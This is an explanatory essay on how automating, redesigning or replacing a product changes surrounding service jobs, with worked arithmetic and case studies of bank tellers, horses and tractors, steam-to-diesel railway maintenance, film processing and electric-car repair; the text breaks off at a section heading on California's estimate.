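# How automating one product changes the repair, insurance, licensing and support jobs around it

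## Which jobs surround a product and what determines their number

A widely used product creates work for many people who neither make nor operate it. Mechanics, for example, service cars, body shops repair and repaint them after crashes, and tow truck drivers collect them when they break down. Claims adjusters estimate for insurers what a damaged car will cost to repair and how much the insurer should pay. Driving examiners test people who want to drive. When engineers automate or redesign the car, the number of these jobs also changes, often years after the change reaches the factory and sometimes in the opposite direction from the number of factory jobs.

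The core product is the good, machine or task that changes, such as a car, the driving of a car or a computer program. Surrounding service work is the paid work that exists because the core product is in use, including repair, insurance, licensing, inspection, installation and support. The first-order effect of a change is its effect on the jobs of people who make or operate the core product. The second-order effect is the resulting change in surrounding service work, among suppliers and in other industries. If taxi firms switch to driverless cars, the loss of drivers' jobs is the first-order effect. A fall in the number of driving tests and examiners is a second-order effect.

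Economists use "displacement" for cases where a machine or program takes over a task and the person who did it loses the work, and "reinstatement" for cases where new tasks for people appear after firms adopt a technology. Neither term fits the driving examiner well. Software displaces the taxi driver, but it doesn't take over the examiner's task of giving driving tests. The examiner loses work because people stop needing the test. Many forecasts of AI and employment start from an exposure score, an estimate of the share of an occupation's own tasks that AI could do or speed up. An examiner could have a low exposure score and still lose the job, so forecasts based on these scores could miss such losses.

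Studies of technology and jobs can also miss these effects because of which firms or industries they cover. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies and found more support for the job-creating effects of technology than for displacement. They count jobs up and down the supply chain as reinstatement, and they point out that a study confined to some firms or industries cannot detect those jobs. They also infer that most of the jobs robots create come from building and maintaining the robots, and maintenance is one of the service jobs that surround a product. Because they tallied studies by the direction of the result, their review does not estimate how many jobs come through each channel. To study suppliers, economists usually use an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from the others, which lets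 them trace a change in one industry through the rest.

### Automating, redesigning and replacing

People often use "automation" for three changes that do quite different things to the surrounding jobs.

Engineers can automate the use of a product, such as driving a car. A driverless car still has tyres and brakes, can still crash and still needs insurance, but it has no driver to test and license.

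Redesigning a product can also reduce the service it needs. An electric car has no engine oil to change and no exhaust to rust through. A person still drives it, so it is only an analogy for automation, but a useful one because a large change in the need for service is already happening.

A different product can also replace the old one outright, as digital cameras replaced film. The trades around the old product, such as film processing, then lose their customers no matter how good or cheap their work is.

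The economist James Bessen (2016) similarly separates automation from other causes of job loss. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* examines why some of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had vanished by 2010. Many had gone because demand for the service fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because the technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Elevator operators were the only occupation whose disappearance Bessen attributed largely to automation. Bessen treats self-service separately, because an airline ticket kiosk shifts the agent's work to the traveller and may not reduce the labour that a ticket takes. It does reduce the paid labour, however, which is what matters when counting jobs.

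Real products combine these changes. A driverless electric taxi automates the driving, needs less servicing, and may also replace a car that somebody would otherwise have owned. Estimating the effect on repair shops means working out how much each change contributes.

### An identity for counting service workers

The number of people in a surrounding trade follows from four quantities:

service workers = installed base × service intensity × labour hours per service ÷ hours per worker per year

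The installed base is the number of units in use, not the number sold in a year. Service intensity is how often in a year one unit in use needs the service. Labour hours per service is the working time that one repair, claim, test or support case takes. Dividing the total hours by the hours one person works in a year gives the number of workers.

Suppose a hypothetical product has 1,000,000 machines in use. Each needs 2 services a year, each service takes 2 hours, and a technician works 1,600 hours a year, so the work takes 4,000,000 hours a year, or 2,500 technicians. If the maker releases a version that needs half as many services, and 30% of the machines in use are the new version, the average machine needs 1.7 services a year and the work takes 2,125 technicians, 15% fewer. If the number of machines in use has also grown by 10%, the work takes about 2,338 technicians, 6.5% fewer than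 the original 2,500.

The last case shows why the choice of baseline matters. Had the old machine stayed and the installed base still grown by 10%, the trade would have needed 2,750 technicians instead of 2,338. The difference of 412 is the number of jobs forgone, meaning the gap between projected employment with and without the change. Only about 162 of those jobs existed at the start, out of 2,500, and retirements and departures could account for that reduction without any layoffs. The other 250 or so never existed, so it would be wrong to report all 412 as "jobs lost".

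The formula is true by definition, so errors in an estimate come from using a wrong value for one of the quantities or holding it fixed when it changes. Hours per service is a common source of error. If the new machines need half the services but each takes 3 hours because the parts are harder to reach, the trade needs about 2,312 technicians, and the loss is 7.5% instead of 15%.

Service intensity can also change with the size of the installed base. Wear depends more on miles driven than on the number of cars. If one shared driverless car replaced three private ones and covered all their miles, the installed base would fall by two thirds, but the shared car's tyres would wear out three times as fast. Tyre-fitting work therefore need not fall with the number of cars.

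In some trades, the number of jobs does not change smoothly with the amount of work. A tow company that promises to come at any hour needs a driver on the night shift whether it gets two calls or ten. When breakdowns fall, that driver at first spends more time idle, and the company cuts the job only later.

### Why fleets lag sales

Makers and the press report a product's sales, but the service work around it depends on how many units are in use. For long-lived products, a new type's share of sales can be very different from its share of units in use. Suppose that cars last 15 years and the fleet stays the same size. Owners then replace one fifteenth of the fleet, about 6.7%, each year. If a new kind of car jumps to 88% of sales and stays there, its share of the fleet grows by 88% ÷ 15, or about 5.9 percentage points, a year. In Norway, electric cars made up most new sales while they were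 still a minority of the cars on the road.

The table puts that pace into the invented example, with 2,500 technicians at the start and a new type that needs half the services.

| Years after the jump in sales | New type's share of sales | New type's share of the fleet | Technicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 2,500 |
| 1 | 88% | 5.9% | 2,427 |
| 5 | 88% | 29% | 2,133 |
| 10 | 88% | 59% | 1,767 |
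| 15 | 88% | 88% | 1,400 |

A trade that will end up 44% smaller loses under 3% of its work in the first year, so an observer at the end of that year would probably conclude that the new product hardly affects service jobs.

Real fleets turn over less neatly, because cars last for different lengths of time and some new ones are wrecked early and need replacing. If each car, whatever its age, had a one in fifteen chance of leaving the road each year, the new type would make up about 57% of the fleet after 15 years and would keep rising towards 88% for decades. The effect on workshops is slower still, because a new car of the old type would also have needed little repair in its first years. Mechanics therefore lose work only as cars of the new type get older.

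### When cheaper use creates service jobs

The analysis so far holds the installed base fixed, but automation often makes a product cheaper to use, and people then use more of it. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises purchases by about 5%. Demand is elastic when the elasticity is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

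When automation lowers a product's price, the number of people who make or operate it grows if the price elasticity of demand is above roughly 1 and shrinks if it is below. If a machine cuts the labour in each unit by 10% and competition lowers the price by 10%, an elasticity of 1.5 raises sales by 15%, and the industry needs 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035 times its old workforce. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 5%, and the industry needs 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 times its old workforce, a loss of 5.5%.

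In an article for the economics site VoxEU, Bessen used this condition to explain why the American cotton, steel and car industries added workers for a long time while they automated and later shed them, even though productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in both phases. He argues that demand became saturated. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts increased sales only a little.

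The condition assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per unit. Where wages make up only 40% of the price, a 10% saving in labour can lower the price by about 4%, so demand needs an elasticity of about 2.5 to keep employment constant. Bessen avoids this problem by directly measuring how demand responds to labour productivity.

Surrounding service jobs can grow at a lower elasticity of demand. Tyre fitting, for example, is a complement to driving, so people buy more of it when they drive more. If each mile needs as much service as before, any increase in miles raises service employment, even at an elasticity of 0.2. Jobs can fall, however, when the change that makes use cheaper also cuts the service needed per mile. In the invented example, the new machines cut service hours per unit of use by 15% and use grew by 10%, so jobs fell by 6.5%. A 20% fall in the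 cost of use with an elasticity of 0.5 would produce that growth in use. To keep 2,500 people in the trade, use would have had to grow by 17.6%, which takes an elasticity of about 0.9 at the same price cut.

*AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) cites an estimate that cars generated 7.5 million jobs, about ten times as many as they displaced and some 10% of employment at the time. Because car use grew enormously, this favorable case is a poor guide to a product that most households already own.

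Prices matter inside the surrounding trades too. Demand for a mechanic is a derived demand, one that comes from demand for something else, since nobody wants a brake pad changed for its own sake. Alfred Marshall set out rules for such cases and John Hicks refined them, and textbooks call them the Hicks–Marshall rules. They cover how many jobs go when a group of workers becomes more expensive. Employment falls further:

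- when customers for the final service are sensitive to its price;
- when employers can easily use machines or other inputs in place of the workers;
- when suppliers of those other inputs can provide more without charging more;
- when wages are a large share of the total cost. Hicks showed that this holds only if customers can give up the service more easily than employers can give up the workers.

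For a service that uses labour and one other input, available in any quantity at a fixed price, the rules reduce to a formula:

elasticity of labour demand = labour's share of cost × elasticity of demand for the service + (1 − labour's share) × ease of substitution

"Ease of substitution" is the percentage by which employers change their mix of inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. Suppose labour is half of a repair bill, the elasticity of demand for repairs is 0.4 and the ease of substitution is 0.2. The elasticity of demand for mechanics' hours is then 0.3, so a 10% rise in their pay reduces those hours by about 3%.

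If cars break down less and demand for mechanics' hours drops by 15%, the same estimate implies that each 10% cut in pay would restore only 3% of hours, so wages would have to fall by about half to make up the loss. Most mechanics would leave for other work well before that, which is why a drop in service intensity tends to reduce the number of jobs more than it reduces pay. The number of driving examiners depends on how many people need a licence and hardly at all on what examiners earn, because the law requires the test, the fee is a small part of the cost of learning to drive, and learners can't choose a substitute.

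### Bank tellers and cash machines

The bank teller is the standard example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines do part of a teller's own work, so they affect tellers more directly than driverless cars affect mechanics. But teller jobs still depend on bank branches, so the identity is easy to apply. The number of tellers equals the number of branches times the number of tellers per branch.

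Banks installed the first American cash machines in the 1970s and began using many more of them in the mid-1990s. Bessen (2015) reported in *Toil and Technology*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling products and helping customers whom machines could not serve, especially small businesses. Bessen concluded that teller jobs did not disappear, and later described banks' demand for branches as elastic.

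Tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, or 35%, while the number of branches grew by 43%. Together these changes leave 7% fewer tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep the number of tellers the same.

A bigger problem is that the figures appear to count all branch employees, not only tellers. An earlier Federal Reserve paper, Hannan and Hanweck's *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (2008), reports the same drop from 20 to a little over 13 for all employees per commercial bank branch. The number of branches supports this reading. The United States had just over 90,000 bank branches at the peak around 2010, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). At 13 tellers each, they would have employed some 1.2 million tellers, about twice as many as the government ever counted in those years.

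The 43% figure also needs care, because it covers only urban branches of commercial banks and runs to 2006, two years past the end of the staffing figures. During those years commercial banks were replacing savings associations, another kind of lender, sometimes by buying them. Hannan and Hanweck found that urban branches of both kinds together grew by only 13%. If staff per branch fell to 0.65 of its earlier level, 13% more branches would leave total branch staff down 27%. That is a rough upper limit on the fall, since savings associations' branches shrank only from about 13 employees to 12, but at that figure the new branches fall far short of making up for the smaller staff in each one.

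Teller numbers nevertheless held up. Econlife (2015), a secondary source, gives 500,000 tellers in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, while cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* lists 552,860 tellers. If both the staffing figures and these counts are right, most of the people who left the branches were not tellers. Morisi (1996), in the Bureau's journal, described an industry "managing growing assets with fewer workers" and attributed this to failures and mergers, and possibly also to cash machines. The Cleveland Fed commentary *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) also reported a considerable drop in bank employment over the previous decade.

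The evidence that the cash machine caused the new branches is thin. Hannan and Hanweck followed more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004 and found that urban markets gained about 10% more branches when a state lifted its limits on branching. A 10% rise in population was associated with 7% more urban branches, and a 10% rise in income per head with 6% more. Between 1988 and 2005, the US population grew by 21% and real disposable income by nearly 66%. Applied to that growth, the urban estimates predict close to 40% more branches, three times the actual increase. The estimates come from differences between markets, so they are weak evidence about the whole country, but they leave no growth in branches that only the cash machine could explain.

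Hannan and Hanweck found that staff per branch fell most in the markets that gained the most branches. They offer Bessen's mechanism, that smaller branches make it worthwhile to open more of them, as one possible reason, but they could not measure technology directly and make no claim about cause. Cheaper branches probably led banks to open some additional ones, but nobody has shown that the effect was large enough to save the tellers' jobs.

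Whether teller jobs appear to have grown also depends on the end year. In the 2016 paper Bessen calculated that full-time equivalent tellers had grown by 2.0% a year since 2000. In FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series based on a household survey, the number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, then fell to 268,000 by 2012. The Bureau counted 607,960 tellers in its May 2007 survey of employers and later counted 560,000 for 2010. Part of the fall therefore came before many customers had mobile banking, which most accounts blame for it.

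After 2010, both the number of bank branches and the number of tellers per branch fell. The Richmond Fed estimates that roughly 20,000 branches have been lost since the peak, and *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025) reports a 19% decline between 2014 and 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 tellers in 2025, 39% fewer than in 2010. Dividing tellers by branches gives about 6 per branch in 2010 and a little under 5 now. The years do not match exactly and credit unions also employ tellers, but on these numbers the decline in branches and the decline in tellers per branch each account for about half of the lost teller jobs.

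The Bureau of Labor Statistics twice failed to predict the decline in bank teller jobs. In 2006 there were about 608,000 tellers, and the Bureau projected 13% growth by 2016 because banks were opening branches in grocery stores and shopping malls. Its next projection, based on 2010 employment, was 567,300 tellers in 2020, although it warned that online and mobile banking would reduce demand. The count in May 2020 was 423,570. Both times, the Bureau expected the number of branches to keep rising or at least hold steady.

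Writers on AI still usually cite the cash machine to reassure readers about jobs. *Working with AI* (2025), a study that scores occupations by how far AI applies to their work, cites it as an automation that increased the number of teller jobs. In Fortune (2026), the chief economist of the fund manager Vanguard said that teller employment was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 and that the real disruption came with mobile banking. This account fits the employment counts better, and it matches the difference between automating a task and replacing a product. The cash machine took over some of what tellers did inside a branch, while mobile banking gave customers a reason not to go there. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 294,500 tellers in 2035, 13% fewer than in 2025. It expects fewer branches, and fewer tellers in each as video kiosks let one teller serve several sites.

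## What earlier mechanisation did to surrounding trades

Several older service trades shrank because people stopped using the products those trades served, much as bank telling shrank once customers had mobile banking. Blacksmiths who shod horses, boilermakers who repaired steam locomotives and laboratory workers who developed film all lost work this way.

The evidence on horses is mostly figures for animals, acres and hours of work. For locomotives there are yearly counts of railway jobs, and for film there is an official forecast that can be compared with the outcome.

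### Horses, tractors and cars

The number of working horses fell faster in American cities than on farms. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the farm tractor, cites estimates of 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. That is a fall of 89%, more than half of it after 1920. On farms, the number of work horses and mules peaked at 20.7 million in 1923 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960.

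Olmstead and Rhode measure animals, land and labour, but do not count blacksmiths, harness makers or stable keepers. The identity for service workers gives a rough estimate of the work these trades lost in cities. If a city horse needed as much shoeing, harness and stabling in 1925 as in 1910, that work fell by 89%, the same as the number of city horses. Jobs probably fell less among blacksmiths, who could also repair tools and wagons, than among stable keepers.

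Country blacksmiths had much longer to adjust. One who was 28 in 1923 would have reached 65 in 1960, so retirements could have absorbed much of the decline if few young people entered the trade.

Farms changed slowly partly because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. The tractors of the 1900s could plough and harrow but could not cultivate growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed a team of horses or mules. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work between the rows. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers put on its new models in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. Still, about four fifths of the farms with a tractor in 1940 also kept horses or mules. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

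Much of the labour that tractors saved had gone into keeping horses rather than driving them. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that in 1944 tractors saved about 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of caring for draft animals, compared with 1917–21. Farmers saved another 1.1 billion hours because they had less feed to grow, though this was partly due to cars and trucks. Counting only field work would therefore have missed about two thirds of the savings.

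Tractors needed far less care than horses. Between 1944 and 1960, the time farms spent looking after horses fell from 792 million hours a year to 109 million, while the time they spent repairing and maintaining tractors and related equipment rose by roughly 100 million hours, or about one new hour for every seven lost. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, the figure Olmstead and Rhode use, horse care lost the equivalent of about 340,000 full-time workers and tractor upkeep gained about 50,000. Farm families and hired hands did much of this work among their other chores, so these amounts of labour can't be read as jobs in a trade.

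The tractor created paid work mostly off the farm. In 1955 farmers spent $1.1 billion on fuel and lubricants for their tractors and $0.4 billion on repairs and maintenance. Farmers who used horses had spent money on animals, feed, harness and veterinary care, but most of it went to other people in farming. The tractor money went to oil companies, dealers and repair shops. Contractors who did tractor work for their neighbours also emerged as a new trade. About a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal in 1940, a larger share than in the 1920s, and Olmstead and Rhode think contractors probably explain much of the increase in many areas.

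Feed growers lost a market, though not necessarily their jobs. A mature farm horse ate the crop of about three acres a year. The cropland that fed horses and mules peaked at 93 million acres in 1915, and 14 million of them fed animals off the farm. By 1930 only 2 million acres fed off-farm animals, and by 1960 all horses and mules needed just 5 million. Farmers used the freed land to produce food and fibre for people. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that this almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm troubles between the wars, so the loss also reached farmers who had never sold feed for city horses.

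It is harder to say where the workers went. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had cut farm labour by the equivalent of at least 1.7 million workers, 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910, but such totals do not show what jobs people took next. There is better evidence about firms. Apart from Ford, the successful tractor makers came from the farm equipment business, not the car industry. Apparently it was easier for them to learn to make engines than for carmakers to learn to serve farmers. It is unknown whether harness makers had any similar advantage when they moved into garage work.

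Farriers still have customers. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and their relatives in the United States in 1999, and more of them were on farms than in 1960. Owners kept almost all of them for recreation.

### Steam locomotives and the towns that serviced them

Railways replaced the steam locomotive much faster than farmers replaced the horse. According to Census Bureau figures in *The Death Of Steam* (White, 2025), 22,590 steam locomotives and 19,014 diesels were in service in 1951. By 1955, the steam fleet had shrunk by 72% to 6,266, while the number of diesels had grown to 26,563.

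Railways replaced steam locomotives with diesels before the steam locomotives wore out. General Motors (1947), which built diesels, studied the Union Pacific line between Salt Lake City and Los Angeles and proposed replacing 159 steam locomotives with 75 diesels. Most of the steam locomotives that hauled through freight there were only about nine years old. General Motors calculated that the savings would repay the railway's investment in about six years. This was a sales proposal, but the speed of the national change suggests that railway managers found such calculations convincing. The gap between a new product's share of sales and its share of units in use therefore closes quickly when the product saves its owner enough to justify scrapping machines that still work.

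#### Why diesels needed fewer stops

A steam locomotive boils water, uses the steam to push its pistons and lets most of it escape, so it has to keep taking on water. A large one could evaporate more than 70,000 pounds of water an hour, or about 8,400 gallons, according to Agnew's 1952 MIT doctoral thesis, *The Diesel-Electric Locomotive and the Railway Employees*. A diesel locomotive burns oil in an engine that drives a generator, which powers electric motors on the wheels. It needs water only for cooling and, on passenger trains, for heating the carriages, and it can carry enough water for several days.

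Steam locomotives also had to stop for fuel. Agnew reports that a typical one turned about 7% of the energy in its fuel into useful work at the wheels, against about 30% for a diesel. St. George News' *Railroad day; Caliente is born, dies and revives* (2016) puts steam engines' water stops every 20 miles, while Invention & Technology's *The Diesel Revolution* gives about 100 miles between stops for fuel and water. The shorter distance probably describes early engines, and the longer one later engines with more storage.

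Minerals in the water also corroded the locomotive's boiler and left a crust inside the boiler tubes, which kept heat from reaching the water and could waste up to 12% of the heat. Railways paid to treat the water and employed boilermakers to maintain the boilers. On the Union Pacific line, crews serviced steam locomotives at each engine terminal along the way. Diesels needed no servicing at these terminals and could run 2,000 to 3,000 miles between workshop visits, or about a week at the planned pace.

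Diesels spent less time in the workshop than steam locomotives, so railways needed fewer locomotives. On one New Haven freight line, 15 diesels replaced 46 steam locomotives. Agnew expected a smaller reduction, with two or three diesels replacing three or four steam locomotives, once railways also used diesels on less busy routes and kept some in reserve. In the identity, the installed base and the service intensity both fell, and the two reductions multiplied.

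#### Caliente, Nevada

In "Death by Dieselization" (*American Sociological Review*, 1951), the sociologist W. F. Cottrell described what the switch from steam to diesel locomotives did to Caliente, a town on the Union Pacific line in the Nevada desert. According to the City of Caliente, the railway was complete in 1905, and by 1910 the town had 1,755 residents and was the largest in its county. For more than 40 years it was a major division point, where the railway changed crews and serviced engines.

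Cottrell found that the residents most committed to the town lost the most. Families who owned houses and merchants who owned shops could not move them, and few people wanted to buy property in a town whose main employer was leaving. Young workers who rented rooms could leave and lose little.

None of this entered the railway's calculation. General Motors worked out the cost of locomotives, workshops, fuel, water, repairs and crews, because the railway paid for those. The railway did not own the residents' houses, so a fall in their value cost it nothing. Students who read Cottrell in a course on MIT OpenCourseWare have to consider whether companies are responsible to people who acted on expectations that the companies created. Caliente's homeowners are a good example, since they reasonably assumed when they bought their houses that trains would keep stopping there.

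The diesel left some railway jobs in Caliente. General Motors planned fuel tanks and two switching engines there, and expected more switching work because trains could be longer east of the town. Heavy repairs would go to Los Angeles. In 1948 the railway moved locomotive maintenance from Caliente to Las Vegas. St. George News reports that many former steam stations became ghost towns, but Caliente is still inhabited, so "death" was too strong a word in its case. Cottrell also studied only one town, which had little besides the railway to live on.

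The Santa Fe Railroad also consolidated its repair work. In 1946 it had 26 shops for repairing locomotives and cars, not counting its specialised wheel and passenger-car shops. By 1961 it had one major diesel shop, five minor ones, and a few others for cars and wheels.

#### Which railway workers lost their jobs

National counts show that the loss fell unevenly. *Employment and Changing Occupational Patterns in the Railroad Industry*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin by Yabroff and Kelley, tabulates jobs on the large American railways. The table gives the main groups who maintained equipment.

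| Group | 1947 | 1955 | 1960 | Change, 1947–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilermakers | 13,128 | 4,310 | 2,341 | −82% |
| Blacksmiths | 5,841 | 3,375 | 1,956 | −67% |
| Machinists | 47,357 | 31,621 | 24,699 | −48% |
| Skilled electrical workers | 10,423 | 15,430 | 13,602 | +30% |
| Car repairers, mainly freight | 56,181 | 58,786 | 46,006 | −18% |
| Helpers and apprentices | 98,877 | 56,052 | 26,006 | −74% |
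| Labourers | 78,574 | 52,128 | 31,072 | −60% |
| All equipment maintenance and stores | 370,287 | 273,155 | 184,006 | −50% |

Diesel locomotives had a lot of electrical equipment, so the railways added about 3,200 electricians' jobs to maintain it. Boilermakers, blacksmiths and machinists lost about 37,300 jobs, or nearly twelve for each one added for electricians. The number of electricians peaked in the mid-1950s, then fell as railways ran fewer trains, gained experience with diesels and bought later models that needed less maintenance.

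Helpers, apprentices and labourers, rather than skilled craftsmen, lost most of the jobs. They held just under half of the equipment maintenance jobs in 1947 but accounted for almost two thirds of those lost by 1960. The fall in apprentices also meant that the old crafts were taking in few young people.

The switch to diesel affected maintenance workers more than the crews who operated the trains. Train, engine and yard crews fell from 307,000 to 212,000, a loss of 31%. Equipment maintenance lost 50% of its jobs, nearly twice as many as the crews lost. The engineers' and firemen's unions had feared the diesel and tried to win an extra crew member in the engine rooms of the larger ones, but government emergency boards rejected the demand in 1943 and 1949. Agnew found no noteworthy loss of jobs among engineers and firemen by 1952, which he credited partly to a system that paid crews by time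 or by mileage, whichever came to more.

Agnew concluded that the cost in displaced workers would be "so low that the country cannot afford not to pay it". He wrote soon after steam locomotives had ceased to be the majority of the fleet, and equipment maintenance went on to lose another 89,000 jobs between 1955 and 1960 alone. He may still have been right about the country as a whole, since cheaper freight benefits everyone who buys goods. But Cottrell was measuring the effect on a single town, and a loss that was small nationally could still ruin a place like Caliente.

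Falling traffic and the mechanisation of workshops also contributed to these losses. Rail freight fell by 13% between 1947 and 1960, and passenger traffic fell from 36 billion passenger-miles in 1949 to about 22 billion in 1960. Yabroff and Kelley still call the change to diesels the key factor in equipment maintenance. Boilermakers are the clearest case, because a diesel has no boiler to drive it. The number of locomotives in service fell by 30% and the number of boilermakers by 82%, so the number of boilermakers per locomotive fell by about three quarters.

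The railway counts also overstate the loss somewhat, because part of the repair work moved to factories and was counted as manufacturing. Some railways began to send diesels back to the manufacturer for major overhauls, and blacksmiths lost work because railways now bought replacement parts instead of rebuilding old ones.

### Film and the forecast for its workers

The number of photographic process workers in the United States fell from 86,300 in 2004 to 28,800 in 2014 and 9,200 in 2023. Digital cameras had removed the need to develop film, and people could look at their pictures on a screen without paying for prints.

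The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected the decline in film processing employment before it appeared in the data. The Bureau normally bases its projections on past trends, but its analysts adjusted the model because digital cameras were already replacing film cameras and would clearly reduce demand for processing. They projected that employment would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) uses this case to illustrate how the Bureau allows for new technology, an approach it now also applies to AI.

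Employment in the trade fell by 67%, a loss of 57,500 jobs. The Bureau had projected a loss of about 20,400, which implied about 65,900 workers in 2014, more than twice the actual number. Machovec and colleagues give both the projection and the outcome, but they introduce the outcome with "Indeed", as if it confirmed the projection, and don't comment on the difference.

The adjustment had some value. A forecast that continued the earlier trend would have missed the decline altogether, as the Bureau's projections for bank tellers did. Knowing to expect a decline was probably enough for someone deciding whether to train as a film processor.

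The size of the decline mattered more to people already in the trade. The Bureau's projected fall of 23.6% over ten years is about 2.7% a year, which retirements and other ordinary departures can usually cover without layoffs. The actual fall was about 10% a year, a pace that would have reached the Bureau's ten-year figure in about two and a half years. An employer or training agency that planned for the projected decline would have been badly unprepared.

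The error probably arose partly because film processing depended on how many rolls people shot, not on how many film cameras they owned. Once a household bought a digital camera, its spending on processing could stop within weeks, even if its film camera still worked. The lag that protects car mechanics was therefore short or absent for film processors.

According to Machovec and colleagues, the Bureau's projections also assume that the overall pace of technological change will match past experience, and are not designed to capture extremely rapid change. Analysts who start from that assumption could recognise that a product is disappearing and still underestimate the effect. This is an inference from the method, and the Bureau's account of the film case does not test it.

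Machovec and colleagues contrast film with driverless trucks. In the 2010s many people expected these trucks to reduce the number of truck drivers, but the Bureau judged the timing too uncertain and did not adjust its model. Employment of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023, so the Bureau was right not to forecast a fall in those years. However, it chose both examples itself after the results were known, so they can't show how often its judgement is correct.

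The figures do not record what the film processors did next. Much of their former work is now unpaid, because people sort, edit and delete their own pictures. Making phones and running online photo storage created some paid jobs, but a laboratory worker in a local shop was not an obvious candidate for them.

### How far the three cases generalise

In all three cases, work in the old trades fell as people stopped using the product, and it fell faster where they stopped sooner. City stables lost most of their horses in fifteen years, while farm horses took nearly forty to disappear. Boilermakers lost two thirds of their jobs in eight years. Like the driving examiner, these workers would have had low exposure scores to the machine that ended their trade, because it couldn't do their tasks, such as shoeing horses.

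New service work appeared each time, but it took fewer hours for the same job and was usually in a different place. A laid-off labourer in Caliente could not easily become an electrician in Los Angeles. The car was a partial exception because people travelled so much more that jobs grew overall, in factories and other industries as well as in service work. Diesel locomotives did not increase rail traffic in the same way, and it fell.

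Workers who mainly repaired freight cars lost 18% of their jobs, against 82% for boilermakers on the same railways. The number of freight car repairers even rose slightly until 1955. Diesels replaced steam locomotives but left freight cars much as they were, so the trades that served the cars kept most of their work. This difference between trades is probably a better guide to the effects of automation than the overall job totals. Automating a car's driving also leaves much of the car unchanged, including its tyres, brakes and bodywork.

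Rival products replaced horses, steam locomotives and film outright, so these cases are weak evidence about products that people keep using after engineers automate one part of them. They are also famous because the trades around them collapsed. Trades that grew or hardly changed when their product changed attract few historians, so well-known cases make collapse look more common than it is. Until about 2010, bank tellers would have been an example of a trade that did not collapse.

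Three cases picked in this way cannot show how likely a surrounding trade is to shrink, or how much it typically shrinks. To estimate these, a researcher would need a list of products that changed, chosen without regard to what happened next, and counts of the service workers around each one before and after the change. They would also need records that follow individual workers, because totals do not separate retirements from layoffs.

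## Electric vehicles and repair work

Electric cars are reducing some kinds of repair work more than others, because they have no combustion engine but still have wheels, brakes and bodies. The railways' switch to diesel had a similar effect, as boilermakers lost most of their work while freight car repairers kept most of theirs. The number of cars and the miles people drive need not change, so electric cars affect garages almost entirely through how often cars need service and how many hours of labour each service takes. Most of the available numbers are forecasts. A Californian regulator and a Norwegian trade association have published theirs in enough detail to check.

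### Which repair work goes and which stays

Much of a garage's routine work deals with the heat, soot and friction produced by petrol and diesel engines. Mechanics change the oil and filters every year or so. As the car ages, they replace timing belts and rusted exhausts and repair clutches and gearboxes. A battery-electric car has no engine, no exhaust and usually only one gear, so nearly all of this work disappears.

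| Work on a petrol car | The same work on a battery-electric car |
|---|---|
| Engine oil, spark plugs, timing belts | None |
| Exhaust and emission controls | None |
| Clutch and gearbox | A single-speed gearbox that seldom needs attention |
| Brakes | Less pad wear, though discs can rust from lack of use |
| Tyres, steering, suspension | Much the same, with faster tyre wear on heavy cars |
| Air conditioning, glass, bodywork | Much the same |
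| Low-voltage wiring and sensors | Much the same, plus a high-voltage battery, charging equipment and motor electronics |
| Software faults | More of them, some of which the maker can fix remotely |

Brake pads last longer on electric vehicles because the driver mostly slows the car with regenerative braking, in which the motor works as a generator and returns energy to the battery.

When a customer switches to an electric car, a garage probably loses more than the income from oil changes. Regular oil changes also let mechanics spot other problems, such as worn tyres or leaking shock absorbers. Electric cars still need those repairs, but their owners may ask for them later or go to a tyre shop instead.

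The effect on a mechanic depends on their speciality. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational guide, *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*, describes several. Transmission technicians and rebuilders, who repair gearboxes, are in much the same position as the boilermakers. Front-end technicians, who work on steering, suspension and wheel alignment, keep nearly all their work, as do air-conditioning technicians. Diagnostic technicians lose the engine and emissions part of their job and keep the electrical part.

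Some technicians already specialise in electric cars and look for problems with batteries, regenerative brakes and motors. They need extra training because the main battery runs at several hundred volts, and they must disconnect it and check that the circuit is dead before touching the circuit. They also need the maker's software and repair data, which independent garages cannot always get.

Plug-in hybrids have a battery that the owner charges from the mains and also a petrol engine, so they still need oil and exhaust work. A forecast that counts them as fully electric overstates how much repair work garages will lose.

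### How California estimated the effect on jobs

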